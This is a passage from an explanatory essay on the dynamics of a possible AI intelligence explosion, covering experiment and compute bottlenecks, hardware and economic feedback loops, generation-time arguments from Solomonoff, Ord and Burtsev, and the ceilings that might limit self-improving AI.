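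Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings "inconclusive". They suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers would help almost as much as doubling both, the shortage of experiments is not yet serious. But the managers' answers would cover only present conditions, and experiments might be much scarcer in a laboratory with a million artificial researchers.

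### Working around the slow part

Suppose a 100-day research project consists of 90 days of thinking and programming and 10 days of training models. A machine that thinks ten times as fast finishes in 19 days, and one that thinks a hundred times as fast finishes in just under 11. Even infinitely fast thinking leaves the 10 days of training, so faster thinking alone can make the project at most ten times faster.

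This arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the remaining tenth stays as it is. A designer can work around the slow part if something else can do the same job. If tests on smaller models are informative enough to reduce the ten days of training to two, the maximum speedup rises from 10 times to 50. If the ten days consist of ten separate runs, a laboratory with enough chips can do them all at once, in one day. That doesn't work if each run depends on the result of the previous one, as it often does when researchers are learning what to try next.

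The laboratory could also start the next project before the first finishes training. It would then complete more projects a year, but each would still take at least ten days. This seriously restricts the sequence, because a new machine cannot help design its successor until its own training ends. Extra chips that let a laboratory train ten machines at once are therefore much less helpful than a method that trains one machine in a tenth of the time.

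When a laboratory removes one bottleneck, another usually takes its place. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev, includes a quantity for the share of the potential gain from better AI researchers that reaches the next system. Limits on human review, experimental capacity and secure code execution can reduce that share as AI generates more work. For example, if people have to check every change and can check 100 a day, a machine that proposes 10,000 a day helps mainly if it can pick out the best 100, so improving its judgement would help more than making it faster.

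### Hardware that AI helps to build

A shortage of chips need not be permanent, since AI systems could help produce more and better ones. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes two such routes in its list of feedback loops. AI could design better chips for existing manufacturing processes, or develop new tools and processes for making chips. Success at either would increase the compute available for training, experiments and inference.

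These loops take very different amounts of time. A model can redesign its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools, in seconds. Improving the process that trains the next model takes months. The slowest kind of loop could take decades, and Ord's example is developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips. Designing a better chip for existing factories falls in between, because it avoids the wait for new manufacturing technology but someone still has to manufacture, install and power the chip. Faster thinking speeds up the design work at each stage more than it speeds up manufacturing and construction.

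More capable AI also brings in money, which can buy more chips even if chip design doesn't improve. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still fund most of their spending. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Most models of a software explosion hold hardware fixed to isolate the effect of software, not because anyone expects it to stay fixed over the next few years.

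The economic loop can add to the software loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the loops total more than 1. As an invented example, suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.5, a 1% rise in capability raises income by 0.5%, and 1% more training compute and data raises capability by 1.5%. The economic loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.75. Neither loop could sustain acceleration alone, but together they total 1.25. Growing hardware could therefore sustain a software explosion that would otherwise fade, though only at the speed of investment and construction. Investors may also run out of money, and communities may refuse to have data centres near them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

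Burtsev compares how fast software improves with how fast hardware is built, again using invented numbers. He labels two levels of capability AGI and ASI (artificial superintelligence), and assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI. In a scenario with fairly weak feedback, software alone would take about 12 years to get from AGI to ASI, while the available compute grows by 28% a year. If a laboratory has eight times the compute it needs when its software reaches AGI, it never has to wait for hardware. If it has only twice as much as it needs, it reaches ASI nearly 16 years after AGI. If it has three quarters of what it needs, it reaches AGI about a year late and ASI more than 18 years after that.

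At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, compute would increase a hundredfold in less than four years, so Burtsev's rate of hardware growth is slow by current standards. But hardware matters more as software progress speeds up. In his fastest scenario, software takes less than half a year to get from the lower level to the higher. Even if the laboratory started with eight times the necessary compute, it would then wait about ten years for enough hardware at his growth rate, or about two years at the recent one. With very strong software feedback, the timing of the sequence could therefore depend mostly on factories and power stations, unless the software also greatly reduced the compute each machine needs.

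### How short can a generation become?

The best-known argument for extremely fast progress depends on machines shortening their own design cycle. Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985, started from the fact that computers double in speed about every two years. If machines take over processor design and run on the processors they design, they work twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

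Solomonoff's argument is about speed. Chalmers points out that it is logically independent of Good's, since a machine that has the same thoughts faster is no more intelligent, but that the two combine well. If each new machine is twice as fast as its maker and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within the four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule this out, but suggests that the process might still push both to their physical limits.

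The falling research productivity behind Moore's law changes Solomonoff's calculation surprisingly little. If each doubling takes about 15% more work than the last, as it did for transistors, it lasts about 57% as long as the one before instead of 50%, and all the doublings are over after about four years and eight months. The weaker assumption is that faster computers speed up all the work in the two years. Suppose that designing a chip takes 18 months and manufacturing it takes six, and that only the design work gets faster. The generations then last 24 months, 15 months, 10½ months and so on, but never less than six. Ten doublings take eight years, and the speed never becomes infinite.

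Ord calls the time it takes to go once around a feedback loop the generation time. He proves that a capability grows without limit in a finite time exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains, added together, exceed every finite level.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, so finite gains can raise capability only to a finite level by then. If the times have a finite total, infinitely many generations fit within it, and capability passes every level unless the gains also have a finite total.

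The generation times have to shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the nth generation takes 1/n as long as the first, a sequence that starts at 24 months continues with 12, 8, 6 and 4.8 months. These times approach zero, but their sum grows without limit. If the nth generation takes 1/n² as long, the sequence runs 24, 6, 2.7, 1.5 and so on, and the total is about 39 months.

If generation times shrink too slowly, larger gains per generation cannot make intelligence infinite by a finite date. Suppose every generation takes three months, and intelligence rises by a factor of 2, then 4, then 16, then 256. The doubling time falls from three months to about 11 days, and growth is far faster than exponential, but intelligence is finite at every date. The equations in earlier sections reach infinity at a finite date because in them each small gain contributes to research immediately,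 rather than at the end of a cycle. Ord concludes that real feedback loops normally produce growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite.

He considers it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some minimum time will remain for training, testing or building things. The table shows how such a minimum changes Solomonoff's sequence. If the minimum is three months, the first three generations last 24, 12 and 6 months, and every later doubling takes three months.

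| Shortest possible generation | Time to 10 doublings (about 1,000 times as fast) | Time to 20 doublings (about 1 million times as fast) |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 4 years | 4 years |
| 3 months | 5¼ years | 7¾ years |
| 12 months | 11 years | 21 years |
| 24 months (no shortening) | 20 years | 40 years |

A floor of three months prevents infinite speed but delays a thousandfold increase by only 15 months, which matters little to anyone worried about, or hoping for, machines that far exceed humans. A floor of a year is a bigger obstacle, but the sequence still reaches a thousandfold increase in about half the time it would take with no shortening. Ord's theorem is therefore a good argument against a literal singularity but a weak one against an intelligence explosion, which does not require anything to become infinite.

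Burtsev's model includes the same kind of delay, between an advance in AI capability and its effect on later research. Let R be the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. However fast research is, a small advance cannot multiply by more than R from one development cycle to the next. For example, with an R of 2 and a delay of six months, a small advance might double in about 16 months. If research ran ten times as fast, it would double in about seven months. Even faster research could not bring the doubling time below six months, because an improvement has to reach the next system before it can lead to another.

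In Burtsev's fastest scenario, improvements in software take half a year to affect research, but the software gets from his AGI level to his ASI level in slightly less time than that. Systems at or above the AGI level therefore can't affect the research before ASI arrives, and all the feedback comes from weaker systems. This means that Good's ultraintelligent machine doesn't contribute to the explosion until it is over. This is possible because capability in Burtsev's model rises continuously while earlier improvements take effect. In a laboratory that releases one large model at a time, the step from AGI to ASI would take at least one full generation if AGI systems had to design the successor.

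### How high is the ceiling?

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases if each generation multiplies capability by the same factor. Progress starts as exponential, at the speed of human research. As machines take over and the generations get shorter, growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generations cannot get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at the start. Finally, growth levels off as the machines approach a ceiling.

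He lists several ceilings at different heights. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game stacked against it, and could not predict everything about a chaotic system. Below this is the limit on how much intelligence a given amount of matter and energy can support. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and reaching the others would take a long time.

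The technology in use sets lower ceilings than physics does. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer that physics allows. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end within this decade, and most of the others think it has already ended. Likewise, the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best program that could run on the same chips. Training data may also lack knowledge that people rarely put into words. And a series of machines may stall before reaching any of these limits because of a weakness in the system it started from.

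Chalmers's reply that humans are unlikely to be near the upper limit is convincing for the two highest ceilings. Evolution had to build brains from living cells, fit them through the birth canal and run them on about 20 watts, and a data centre faces none of these restrictions. If the physical limit is a million times the human level, it makes no practical difference to whether machines will far surpass us, because it would not stop the sequence from reaching a thousand times the human level.

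The reply does much less to rule out the lower ceilings. Physics permits a far better mind, but silicon chips and neural networks trained on human data may not be able to produce one. If the ceiling for such systems were only slightly above the best human, the sequence could start as Good described and end after one or two machines. Some parts of the technology clearly have low ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the programs that carry out basic operations on a chip. If these programs already use half of the chip's capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient.

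Data is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most apparent progress in algorithms has been progress in data, such as better filtering of internet text. Filtering is probably a one-time gain, because a laboratory can remove the bad text only once. Scored practice tasks are more promising, since AI systems could help produce them in large numbers. AlphaGo Zero shows that human data does not always limit how capable a system can become, but a new scientific theory or a business plan cannot be scored as quickly as a game of Go.

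Past growth is weak evidence of how close a ceiling is. In the standard equation for growth that levels off, a system at 1% of its ceiling grows at 99% of the rate it would have with no ceiling, and one at 10% still grows at 90% of that rate. Measurements of AI progress are noisy, so researchers could easily miss a slowdown of this size until the system was much closer to the ceiling.

A ceiling set by one technology also lasts only until that technology is replaced, and in Burtsev's model raising the ceiling could start another period of rapid progress. The a fortiori argument has some force here, since human researchers have replaced one computing technology with another before, and machines that were better researchers should be able to do so too. But a new chip technology may take years of physical development, and a new kind of learning algorithm may require an idea that no existing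 machine can come up with. Progress might then come in short bursts separated by long periods in which each machine is hardly better than the last.
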